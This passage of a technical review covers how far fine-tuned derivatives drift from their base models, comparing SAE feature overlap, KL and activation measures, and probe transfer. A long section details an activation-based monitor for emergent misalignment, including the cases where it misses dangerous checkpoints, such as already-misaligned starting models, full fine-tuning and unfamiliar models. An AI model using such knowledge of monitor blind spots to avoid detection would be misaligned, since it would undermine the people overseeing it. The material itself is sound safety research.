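An older way to count shared features is to train a separate SAE on each model and match their latents. The baseline for this comparison is the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same model, which can be surprisingly low.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, a small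 model, shared 42% of their features, while two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B shared 30%.

Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with 87% accuracy when it would fire.

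*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found more agreement with a looser test that compares only decoder directions. Across 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents, all trained on one layer of GPT-2, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. When sparsity came from an L1 penalty, about 80% of latents reappeared in nearly every other dictionary, compared with 52% when it came from TopK. But the L1 dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well, so stability alone is not a reason to prefer them.

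Dictionary size and training time also affect the floor. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary of 15 latents, and about 93% of them matched across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), of the latents classified as either stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after 1 billion. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents still reappeared in almost no other dictionary.

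Sharing a seed can create the opposite error. Google started all its Gemma Scope dictionaries from the same seed, according to Paulo and Belrose, who think this probably contributed to the good matches other researchers found between dictionaries for neighbouring layers. A shared seed could also inflate the matches between dictionaries for a base model and a derivative, so both the noise floor and the comparison between models should use different seeds.

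Part of the instability arises because a dictionary can divide the same space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Many different sets of a few directions can describe a plane equally well, and each seed produced a different set. Features outside the plane reappeared almost every time, and those inside it about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents differed between dictionaries but occupied roughly the same region of activation space.

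Removing unstable latents also raised the loss much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. Many unstable latents respond to word fragments or punctuation. A derivative whose dictionary lacks a base model's unstable latents may therefore have lost nothing, and weighting the overlap by each latent's effect on the reconstruction would probably give a higher figure than a simple count.

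### Reading a shared fraction

When dictionaries are trained separately, the fraction of features they share can only be interpreted against a noise floor, which is the fraction shared by two dictionaries trained on the same model. If two dictionaries for the base model share 30% of their features, and dictionaries for the base model and its derivative share 27%, the derivative has kept about nine tenths of the overlap that this method can detect, though 27% alone would suggest a drastic change. The floor has to come from dictionaries of the same size, sparsity, layer and training length, since any of these can change the overlap by more than fine-tuning does.

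Because a crosscoder uses the same dictionary for both models, two identical models should come out as almost entirely shared whatever the seed. The seed does affect which concepts the dictionary includes, so a second run may find different derivative-only latents. I would want to see the count of shared latents from several runs, and the same count for a harmless fine-tune of the same base model and for an unrelated model. If the unrelated model also shares 99% of the latents, a derivative's 99.5% is weak evidence that it has stayed close to the base model.

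Even with those comparisons, the shared fraction depends on the recipe used to train the crosscoder. Researchers can use it to rank derivatives of the same base model if they use the same recipe for all of them, but it does not measure the percentage of the base model's concepts that survived. A single latent is better evidence of a specific change, provided it passes latent scaling and reappears under other seeds. Checking whether a latent reappears may not always require more training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses six quantities from a single run to predict which TopK latents will reappear. The predictor works fairly well on other models, but less well on dictionaries with much more training.

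## Which measures predict what a derivative loses

Shenfeld and colleagues made the fullest comparison of the measures on the same models. To predict forgetting, they scored each measure by how well it tracked lost ability. They did not test whether probes or dictionaries built on the original model still worked on the fine-tuned models.

### The toy image task

Most of the comparison uses a three-layer network, small enough to train thousands of times. Its input is a 28 by 28 pixel image plus a number that indicates which of two tasks to do. One task is to classify pictures of clothing. The other is to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

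Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the network on 500 images each of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. In the digit task, any answer with the same parity as the digit is correct, so two networks can both be perfectly accurate with very different output probabilities. One supervised version learned to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another learned to answer 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd digits, while reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity. The researchers varied the learning rate, schedule and stopping point to produce about 500 networks with each of five training methods.

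For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting across all the networks. The R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Activation change, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
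| Activation change, sum of absolute differences | 0.52 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

The output measures used only digit images, so they needed no data from the old task. The Fisher weighting did much worse than KL, even though it used clothing images from the old task, which should have helped it.

A measure scores well only if its relationship to forgetting follows the same curve for all the training methods. Activation change failed because the same amount of change came with different amounts of forgetting under different methods. It may still be useful for comparing derivatives made with the same method.

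An experiment on the labels gives better evidence than the correlations. For each digit, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct output closest in KL to the original network's. This output keeps the network's relative preferences among the right answers. If the network gave 0.3 to "4", 0.1 to "2" and the rest to odd digits, the new target would give them 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised training on labels drawn from these targets caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from the outputs it arrives at.

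### KL and forgetting in language models

In their language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following, pronouns and programming. KL on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They attribute the rest to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They did not publish this figure for the other measures, so the ranking in the table comes only from the three-layer network.

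They did compare activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using language models with similar accuracy on the new task. The CKNNA score, here computed on whole paragraphs, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning therefore changed the model more by this activation measure, as it did by KL, but this doesn't show that the activation measure could rank individual models.

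Later results are less favourable to KL. The correlation of 0.52 in *Retaining by Doing* comes from 18 fine-tunes covering two small models, three tasks and three training methods. In all six combinations of model and task, reinforcement learning produced the smallest KL and the least forgetting of other tasks. But in four of the six, the supervised method with the larger KL caused less forgetting than the other.

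The scale also varied between tasks. One Qwen model lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while a Llama model lost nothing at a KL of 70.6. The rank correlation across the 18 models is 0.54, so a few extreme values don't explain why the correlation is modest. In these results, KL distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, but it isn't a common scale for damage.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) challenges Shenfeld and colleagues more directly. It covers Llama and Qwen models trained on either synthetic news stories or biomedical documents. For the news stories, KL's correlations with losses in instruction following and mathematics ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. For the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, the lowest at −0.55. Each correlation is based on only six models, and with so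 few, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the results are weak evidence for either side.

In the same paper, the skills that suffered most were the ones that chat training had recently added. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 27% on a mathematics benchmark before chat training and 50% after it, then fell to 24% when trained on the news stories. Across the benchmarks, the gain from chat training correlated with the later loss at 0.83, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 in the four models tested. Comparing the benchmark scores of a chat model and its base model gives some idea of which skills are at risk, which no single distance could do.

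Another exception is GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares it with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. With evolution strategies, KL rose as performance on the old task fell, but with GRPO that performance stayed stable across a wide range of KL.

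### KL on the old task and on the new one

Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting using KL measured on prompts from the old task. If answers receive scores between 0 and 1, the average score can't fall by more than the total variation between the two models' responses. Pinsker's inequality then gives

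$$\text{loss of score} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}}$$

where KL is the total over a response. At 0.02 nats, a model can lose at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing, and a 500-token response reaches 2 nats with only 0.004 nats per token. The guarantee is therefore useful only for derivatives that have barely changed on those prompts.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, which offers no such guarantee, because a model can change its answers to the new task a great deal without changing its answers elsewhere. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which builds on their result, assumes the relationship only between models that do equally well on the new task. This restriction is sensible, and it rules out a universal KL threshold.

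### Weight and activation measures on larger models

The plain size of the weight change has been a poor predictor of forgetting in language models too. *MixSD* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, compares about 40 checkpoints at each of three model sizes. The squared length of the weight change correlated with forgetting at 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. A ratio based on Fisher values, which is above 1 when the changes are concentrated in weights that strongly affect the outputs, did better, at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57.

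*Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) sets a maximum drift in the model's outputs in advance and treats fine-tuning as a choice among the directions that stay within that limit. Different directions can lead to very different results for the same amount of drift.

Activation measures did much better in a study of CLIP, the model that matches images with text. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, made 48 fine-tunes on satellite images or pet breeds. Retention was the share of CLIP's original accuracy that each fine-tune kept on a set of everyday objects it had not been fine-tuned to recognise. These are the rank correlations with retention, ignoring signs, for those fine-tunes and for 48 more on textures and traffic signs:

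| Measure | Satellite images and pets | Textures and traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, averaged over 12 blocks | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Change in the output embedding | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Relative weight change | 0.84 | 0.88 |

CKA's success is surprising because it can miss a lot of damage, but the changes in these runs were large and easy to detect. The highest learning rate was over 30 times the lowest, and retention ranged from about 4% to 100%. Any measure that grows with the amount of training should do fairly well across that range. Within a single dataset and training method, CKA's average correlation was 0.79. The runs also used only 16 distinct settings, which is too few to show that CKA was better than the other two measures.

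Even so, Xia's results show that CKA can give an early warning. It needed only a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task, and after the first of six epochs it ranked the runs as accurately as it did at the end. Weight change was misleading in one case, where retraining only the last block moved the weights more than one of the full fine-tunes did, but retention was 84%, compared with 22% for the full fine-tune. Xia did not measure KL, so these results don't show whether it would have done better.

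*The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports rank correlations above 0.92 between lost accuracy and each of its activation measures, including CKA and Procrustes. However, its tests include random noise and rounding, which damage a model fairly indiscriminately. Fine-tuning can remove one ability and leave the others intact, and this selective loss is harder to detect with an overall distance.

### Activation similarity and dictionary transfer

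Far less evidence exists on whether distance predicts when a base-model tool will fail. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues tested two pairs of models: Gemma-2B and a fine-tune for Python, and Mistral-7B and a fine-tune for mathematics. They used published base dictionaries at one layer of each model and about 256,000 tokens of the text the dictionaries had been trained on.

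| | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the two models' activations | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Unexplained variance, base model | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Unexplained variance, fine-tune | 11.27 | 0.42 |
| Loss added by splicing, base model | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Loss added by splicing, fine-tune | 4.21 | 0.16 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activity in the two models | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The dictionary transferred in the pair whose activations were more similar. But with only two pairs, any measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly. The Gemma result was also predictable, because the Python model came from the Gemma chat model on which Kissane and colleagues had already seen base dictionaries fail. Kutsyk and colleagues call the relationship anecdotal and ask for a more thorough study. They did not test either fine-tune on the kind of text it was made for.

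Commenting on the study, a former Google employee guessed that Google had distilled the two original Gemma models separately from larger ones, which would explain their low cosine. He or she also thought Mistral's cosine of 0.96 meant its models were almost identical. Another reader suggested looking for latents that never fire in the fine-tune, as a sign of concepts it can no longer recognise. The researchers replied that a single dictionary can't distinguish a lost concept from one that has moved to a new direction.

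A high cosine between base and fine-tuned activations doesn't guarantee that their latents are similar. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports a cosine of 0.96 between layer 22 activations of Gemma 3 1B before and after training on 2,000 logical-inference examples. When the base dictionary processed both sets of activations, the cosine between the resulting latents was only 0.56. Part of that drop may be noise, but anyone who relies on the names of those latents would need to check them again.

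Nobody appears to have published a larger study of distance and dictionary transfer. For probes, the closest study is Tsatsos's comparison of eight derivatives, which found no clear relationship between how far the safety direction rotated and how much AUROC changed. The published figures give a correlation of −0.78 between the two, but much of it seems to arise because harmful and harmless prompts became easier to separate in some of the chat models, including the two whose safety direction rotated least.

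A fairer test compares each transferred probe with one trained on the derivative itself. In that test, the correlation between the angle and the accuracy lost by transferring is 0.15. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but there is little sign of one. If rotation were the only change, the distilled models' probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the available separation between harmful and harmless prompts, but they kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes.

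### A table of disagreements

Any two measures can disagree, and how they disagree suggests which earlier findings need checking. In this table, "features" covers both the share of latents the models have in common and how the base dictionary behaves on the derivative.

| Large change | Small change | Example of a derivative | Base-model finding at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Activations | CLIP with only its last block retrained | Anything read from the last block |
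| Weights | Outputs | A model late in a long run of continued training | Probes and steering directions, if concepts have moved |
| Weights | Features | A model whose weights someone rescaled before rounding them | Circuit descriptions that rely on the size of particular weights |
| Activations | Outputs | A model fine-tuned on mostly harmful medical answers, tested with reasoning on | Safe behaviour with reasoning off |
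| Activations | Features (share in common) | ProRL, after unusually long reinforcement learning | Probes, because a crosscoder can count a rotated concept as shared |
| Features (latents that fire) | Activations (cosine) | Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on logical inference | The names of latents |
| Outputs | Features (dictionary fit) | Gemma 3 1B with half its weights pruned by Wanda | Conclusions about what the model can do |

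Two of the rows follow from how the models work. Retraining CLIP's last block can't affect the eleven blocks before it, so CKA averaged over all twelve blocks must be at least 0.92. Rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions leaves the residual stream unchanged, so a crosscoder trained on it finds no difference. The row on continued training is extrapolated from the Pythia models, whose weights kept changing while KL grew slowly.

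The last row is the pruned model from Borobia and colleagues' tests, which the dictionary still fitted well. Shared features can also survive a severe loss of ability. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders on reasoning models whose general performance had fallen severely. Supervised fine-tuning had repurposed shared features and suppressed some features that only the base model used. Galichin and colleagues argue that tracking how existing features drift may explain more than searching for new ones. That would help with these reasoning models.

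The only direct comparison of crosscoder change with KL seems to be a blog post, Blackwell's *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*. Blackwell fine-tuned models on four sets of text, with the same LoRA settings and 50 training steps each time. At 70 billion parameters, the size of the internal change did not predict the size of the output change. Four points are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that one measure can't always substitute for the other.

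### Choosing a measure

Of the measures that take little compute, KL has the best support as a predictor of lost ability, provided the derivatives being compared were trained for the same task. It requires both models' next-token probabilities but not their weights. If prompts from an important old task are available, it makes sense to measure KL on those too. An outsider with only a chat interface can run benchmarks, starting with the skills that chat training added. Someone who can read activations can reasonably use CKA on the new task's inputs instead, particularly for image models.

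No distance has yet predicted tool failure reliably enough to replace testing the tool directly. There is little reason to use a distance for a dictionary, because the direct test takes about as much compute as comparing the derivative's activations with the base model's. The test runs the derivative on unlabelled text, applies the dictionary and measures the unexplained variance. Testing a probe directly requires labelled examples. Without them, the most relevant quantity is how far activations have moved along the probe's direction. Both the dictionary test and this measurement require access to the derivative's activations.

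If a derivative's weights are identical to the base model's up to some layer, its activations up to that layer are also identical for any given text, and so are the readings of any tool used there. Checking this requires both weight files but no data. When the weights differ, the size of the difference is a poor predictor of lost ability. For harmful behaviour, the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

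A crosscoder is better for finding out which concepts changed, but it requires both models' weights and about a day of GPU time, even for a small model. The latents it finds can help researchers choose which probe or circuit to test next, which a single distance can't do.

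## Setting an alarm threshold and checking that it holds

Any of the measures that take less work than the full test can serve as an alarm once someone picks a value above which they will run that test. The most complete published example is the monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built to detect harmful behaviour. Nobody seems to have calibrated an alarm to detect when base-model tools fail, but the same steps apply.

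### From a measure to an alarm

1. Define the failure as a test result. "The probe has stopped working" is too vague, but anyone can check whether a probe misses more than 15% of harmful requests.
2. Gather derivatives of one base model that resemble the ones the alarm will have to judge, and run the full test on all of them. Some of them have to fail.
3. Measure the noise floor by retraining a few of these derivatives with other random seeds. If the cutoff is smaller than the differences between seeds, many alarms will be meaningless.
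4. Choose the cutoff by weighing the cost of a missed failure against the cost of an unnecessary test.
5. Try the alarm on kinds of derivative that played no part in the earlier steps.

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of failed derivatives that the alarm misses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound derivatives that it flags. If a fraction $p$ of derivatives fail, the expected cost per derivative is

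$$p \cdot \text{FNR} \cdot C_{\text{miss}} + \big[\,p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}\,\big]\, C_{\text{test}}$$

Here $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a missed failure and $C_{\text{test}}$ is the cost of a full test. Lowering the cutoff reduces the first term and raises the second. A derivative is worth testing whenever its chance of having failed exceeds $C_{\text{test}}/C_{\text{miss}}$. If a missed failure costs 40 times as much as a test, this ratio is 2.5%, so a good alarm will often flag derivatives that turn out to be fine.

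The number of failures in the collection limits what anyone can conclude about the alarm's false negative rate (FNR). Even if the alarm catches every failure, the collection must contain at least 59 to show, with 95% confidence, that the FNR is below 5%.

### Seven trait directions and a 6% line

Nghiem and colleagues wanted to catch emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They used four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families.

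To define the failure, the researchers had each training checkpoint answer 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. They excluded refusals, code and incoherent text, and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The 6% threshold is between an unmodified model's noise floor of about 1.4% (one answer in 72) and the level of roughly 8% at which they consider misalignment noticeable.

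With so few answers, the labels are uncertain. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if at least five of its 72 answers are misaligned. If the answers are independent, a model with a true rate of 4% will give five or more misaligned answers about 16% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 9% will give four or fewer about 21% of the time. Some of the monitor's apparent errors near this cutoff may therefore be errors in the labels.

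The monitor uses seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. At each checkpoint it averages the activations for its neutral prompts and computes how far the average has moved along each direction:

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\big(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t}{\lVert \bar{h}^{(0)} \rVert}$$

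Here $\bar{h}^{(0)}$ is the average activation before fine-tuning, $\bar{h}^{(k)}$ is the average at checkpoint $k$, and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$. Dividing by the original length makes the models comparable, since their activations differ in size by a factor of about 80.

To calibrate the alarm, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model with LoRA on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests, and mathematics problems. Three seeds per dataset and 13 checkpoints per run gave 156 checkpoints for each model. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven numbers. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

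They tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The number sequences turned out not to make any of the models dangerous. The other two datasets did, and 217 checkpoints were over the line. For comparison, the researchers trained similar alarms on simpler measures:

| What the alarm uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
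|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Movement along the main axis of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Overall activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the weight change as a single number | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The single weight norm did worst, in large part because it adds up the layers. An alarm that used each layer's norm separately missed only a third as many checkpoints. The overall activation shift ranked checkpoints better than you would expect from its 24.0%. Its AUROC was 0.959, against 0.989 for the trait directions, so a lower cutoff would probably have caught many of the missed checkpoints, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

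The choice of directions mattered more than their number. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints and seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, while honesty alone missed only 2.8%. But choosing a smaller set in advance is risky. The best set of three by one calibration criterion was harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, which then missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including all of Llama's.

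### Weaknesses in the calibration

The 2.0% false positive rate depends partly on using a random forest. Gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones, and neither method was clearly better on the calibration data. The difference would matter in practice, where dangerous models are presumably much rarer than in this test. If 20 of 1,000 derivatives were dangerous, both methods would catch nearly all 20, but the random forest would also flag about 20 safe derivatives and gradient boosting about 114.

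The researchers chose the 6% line by comparing candidates from 1% to 20% on the calibration data. Their score gave more weight to avoiding false alarms than to catching dangerous checkpoints, which is an odd preference for an alarm that only triggers further testing. The 5% and 6% lines scored almost equally, and they chose 6% because it missed 8.4% of dangerous checkpoints, while the 5% line missed 16.0%.

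However, moving the line changed both the alarm threshold and the definition of a dangerous checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't show how many more dangerous checkpoints a more sensitive alarm would have caught. A more informative test would have kept the definition at 6% and tried alarms at predicted rates of 3%, 4% and 5%.

Two of the three test datasets also resembled part of the calibration data, since they consist of harmful advice and the calibration data included harmful medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical dataset out of calibration and tested on it, the alarm missed 85% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints and all of Qwen's and Gemma's.

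They repeated this test with a larger pool of datasets. When they calibrated the alarm without any harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice datasets. When they also left out a dataset about reckless sports, it missed 68.0%. Mistral's alarm still worked because its calibration data contained 65 dangerous checkpoints, while Qwen's and Gemma's contained none. A random forest predicts an average of the rates in its training data, so those two alarms could never predict a rate above 6%. An alarm needs examples of failure from the same base model, though they can come from a different subject.

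### Large drift from harmless training

Harmless training can move a model's activations a long way, as it did in Kaplan's tests. To measure this, Nghiem and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from the reckless sports dataset, whose answers endorse dangerous stunts, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each. They fine-tuned each model separately on the harmful answers and the safe ones, with three seeds, and kept everything else the same.

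The table gives the approximate length of the seven-number drift, as a fraction of the original activation's length, at the end of training:

| Model | Drift, harmful answers | Drift, safe answers | Misaligned, harmful answers | Misaligned, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.41 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.12 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
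| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.08 | 26.4% | 0% |

Llama moved farther when trained on safe answers than any of the other three models did when trained on harmful ones, so no single drift cutoff could separate the harmful fine-tunes from the harmless ones across all four models. Within each model, harmful training produced more drift than safe training, but for Llama and Qwen the safe training still produced 72% and 65% as much.

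The pattern across the seven traits separated safe from harmful training much better than size did. For Llama, predicted misalignment after safe training was only 21% of that after harmful training. Across all checkpoints in this experiment, the alarm missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. Four of the six misses were on Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. All six missed checkpoints had measured misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, where the labels are least reliable.

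### Where the threshold stopped working

Nghiem and colleagues also tried the alarm in settings that differed from its calibration. These are the results for the random forest:

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts for extracting the traits | 8.8% | 4.6%, with a lower alarm cutoff |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 8.9%, with a lower alarm cutoff |
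| Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model | 0% | not needed |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 16.4%, after recalibration on that model |
| A starting model that was already misaligned | 100% | no reliable setting |

In the first two cases, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.984 with reworded prompts and 0.93 under full fine-tuning), but its predicted rates were too low. With LoRA, drift built up over about 60 training steps, whereas under full fine-tuning it peaked within 10, so the relationship between drift and misalignment had changed. Gradient boosting failed in much the same way, missing 21.5%. The adjusted figures are optimistic because the researchers used the outcomes to choose the new cutoffs. Similarly, when Tsatsos moved probes to distilled models, the ranking transferred better than the cutoff.

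An alarm calibrated on some models may not work on others. Monitors calibrated on the same four smaller models caught everything on one of the two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen 14B, and nothing on the other. Nothing about either model made this obvious beforehand. Belonging to the same family did not help, since the four smaller models included another Qwen model.

The monitor probably failed on the already misaligned model because it measures change since the start of training, so any damage already present counts as zero. Recalibration produced an alarm that could distinguish worse checkpoints from slightly better ones, but not reliably. With the danger line raised to 22%, for example, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others. This weakness matters when the starting model may itself be a stranger's fine-tune.

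Long training runs caused false alarms rather than misses. An alarm based only on the main axis of drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints from 626-step runs on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, although none of the models became misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues fixed this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and including the number of training steps in the alarm's inputs. The new version flagged at most 2.8% of the Alpaca checkpoints on any model, and it caught every dangerous checkpoint in an equally long run on risky financial advice.

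The monitor also gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, four triggered the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four later. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints 10 steps apart. The monitor can help developers decide which checkpoints to evaluate fully, but they can't rely on it to stop a run before the harm appears.

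Whether an alarm threshold saves work depends on how often people use it. Calibrating one base model took 12 training runs and 156 full evaluations, or about 11,000 graded answers. Someone checking 20 derivatives of that model would do better to run the full evaluation on each. A site that receives hundreds of derivatives could save a lot of work, provided they share a base model and resemble the calibration runs.

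### Thresholds based on compute

Governments also want to know when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too.

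The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply a provider's obligations to someone who modifies a model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

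The Commission reasons that so much extra training will probably change the model's properties and involve enough new data to raise further copyright questions. If the original model posed systemic risks, its provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how those risks would change. The threshold is relative because training a large model takes more computing power than training a small one on the same text.

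The rule applies only to developers other than the model's original provider. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing power it takes. This distinction is legal, so it gives no reason to think that tools built for the base model are any safer to use on the provider's own fine-tunes.

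The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's public summary, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, confirms that they will guide enforcement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The one-third figure could still change, since the Commission has said it may revise its approach as technology and the market develop.

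AI companies have used similar triggers for re-testing their models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of re-testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents. The triggers covered successive versions of a company's own models, so they would not have helped an outsider decide when to re-test a downloaded derivative.

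A legal threshold based on compute is attractive because compute is easy to audit. A developer can estimate it from the number of weights and training tokens, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The estimate requires no test prompts, activations or agreed noise floor, and an auditor can check it against the bills for renting the machines. The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable one at present.

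The compute threshold is only weakly related to what happens inside a model. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a derivative of the same size reaches the threshold with a third as many tokens as the original, or 5 trillion for a model trained on 15 trillion. Nghiem and colleagues made models dangerous with 1,000 examples, each used twice. If an example averages 300 tokens, that is 600,000 tokens, about one eight-millionth of the threshold. Pruning can ruin a model without any further training. A developer could also cross the threshold by training on trillions of tokens of ordinary web text without introducing any harmful behaviour.

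The one-third rule would miss nearly all broken tools and harmful fine-tuning if it were used as an alarm. The European Commission expects few modifications to meet it at present, and its *General FAQ* describes those that do as exceptional. The rule may be a sensible way to decide who has to file documents, but a derivative below the threshold can still need testing.

### A worked decision

Suppose an insurer uses a chat model with 8 billion weights and has trained a probe at layer 16 to detect messages asking for help with fraud. On the original model, the probe misses 8% of such messages. A supplier offers a derivative fully fine-tuned on 20 million tokens of conversations about insurance claims. The insurer wants to know whether the probe will still work on the derivative.

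The base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the derivative is 250,000 times below the Commission's threshold. This is relevant to the supplier's legal duties but gives no information about the probe. The insurer then compares the weight files and finds that the weights differ from the first layer onwards, so the probe's readings may have changed.

The insurer has already calibrated a quick screen for this probe, which it counts as failed if the probe misses more than 15% of fraudulent messages. The screen runs a derivative on 500 unlabelled customer messages and measures how far the probe's average score has moved, in standard deviations of the original scores. Retraining with other seeds changes the result by about 0.1 standard deviations.

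For calibration, the insurer ran both the screen and the full test on 60 earlier fine-tunes, and the probe failed on 12 of them. A full test costs $500, mostly for labelling, and the insurer puts the cost of an undetected failure at $8,000. The total cost includes the full tests on every flagged derivative:

| Run the full test when the score moves by more than | Failures missed, of 12 | Unnecessary tests, of 48 | Total cost |
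|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 20 | $16,000 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 9 | $18,000 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | $37,000 |

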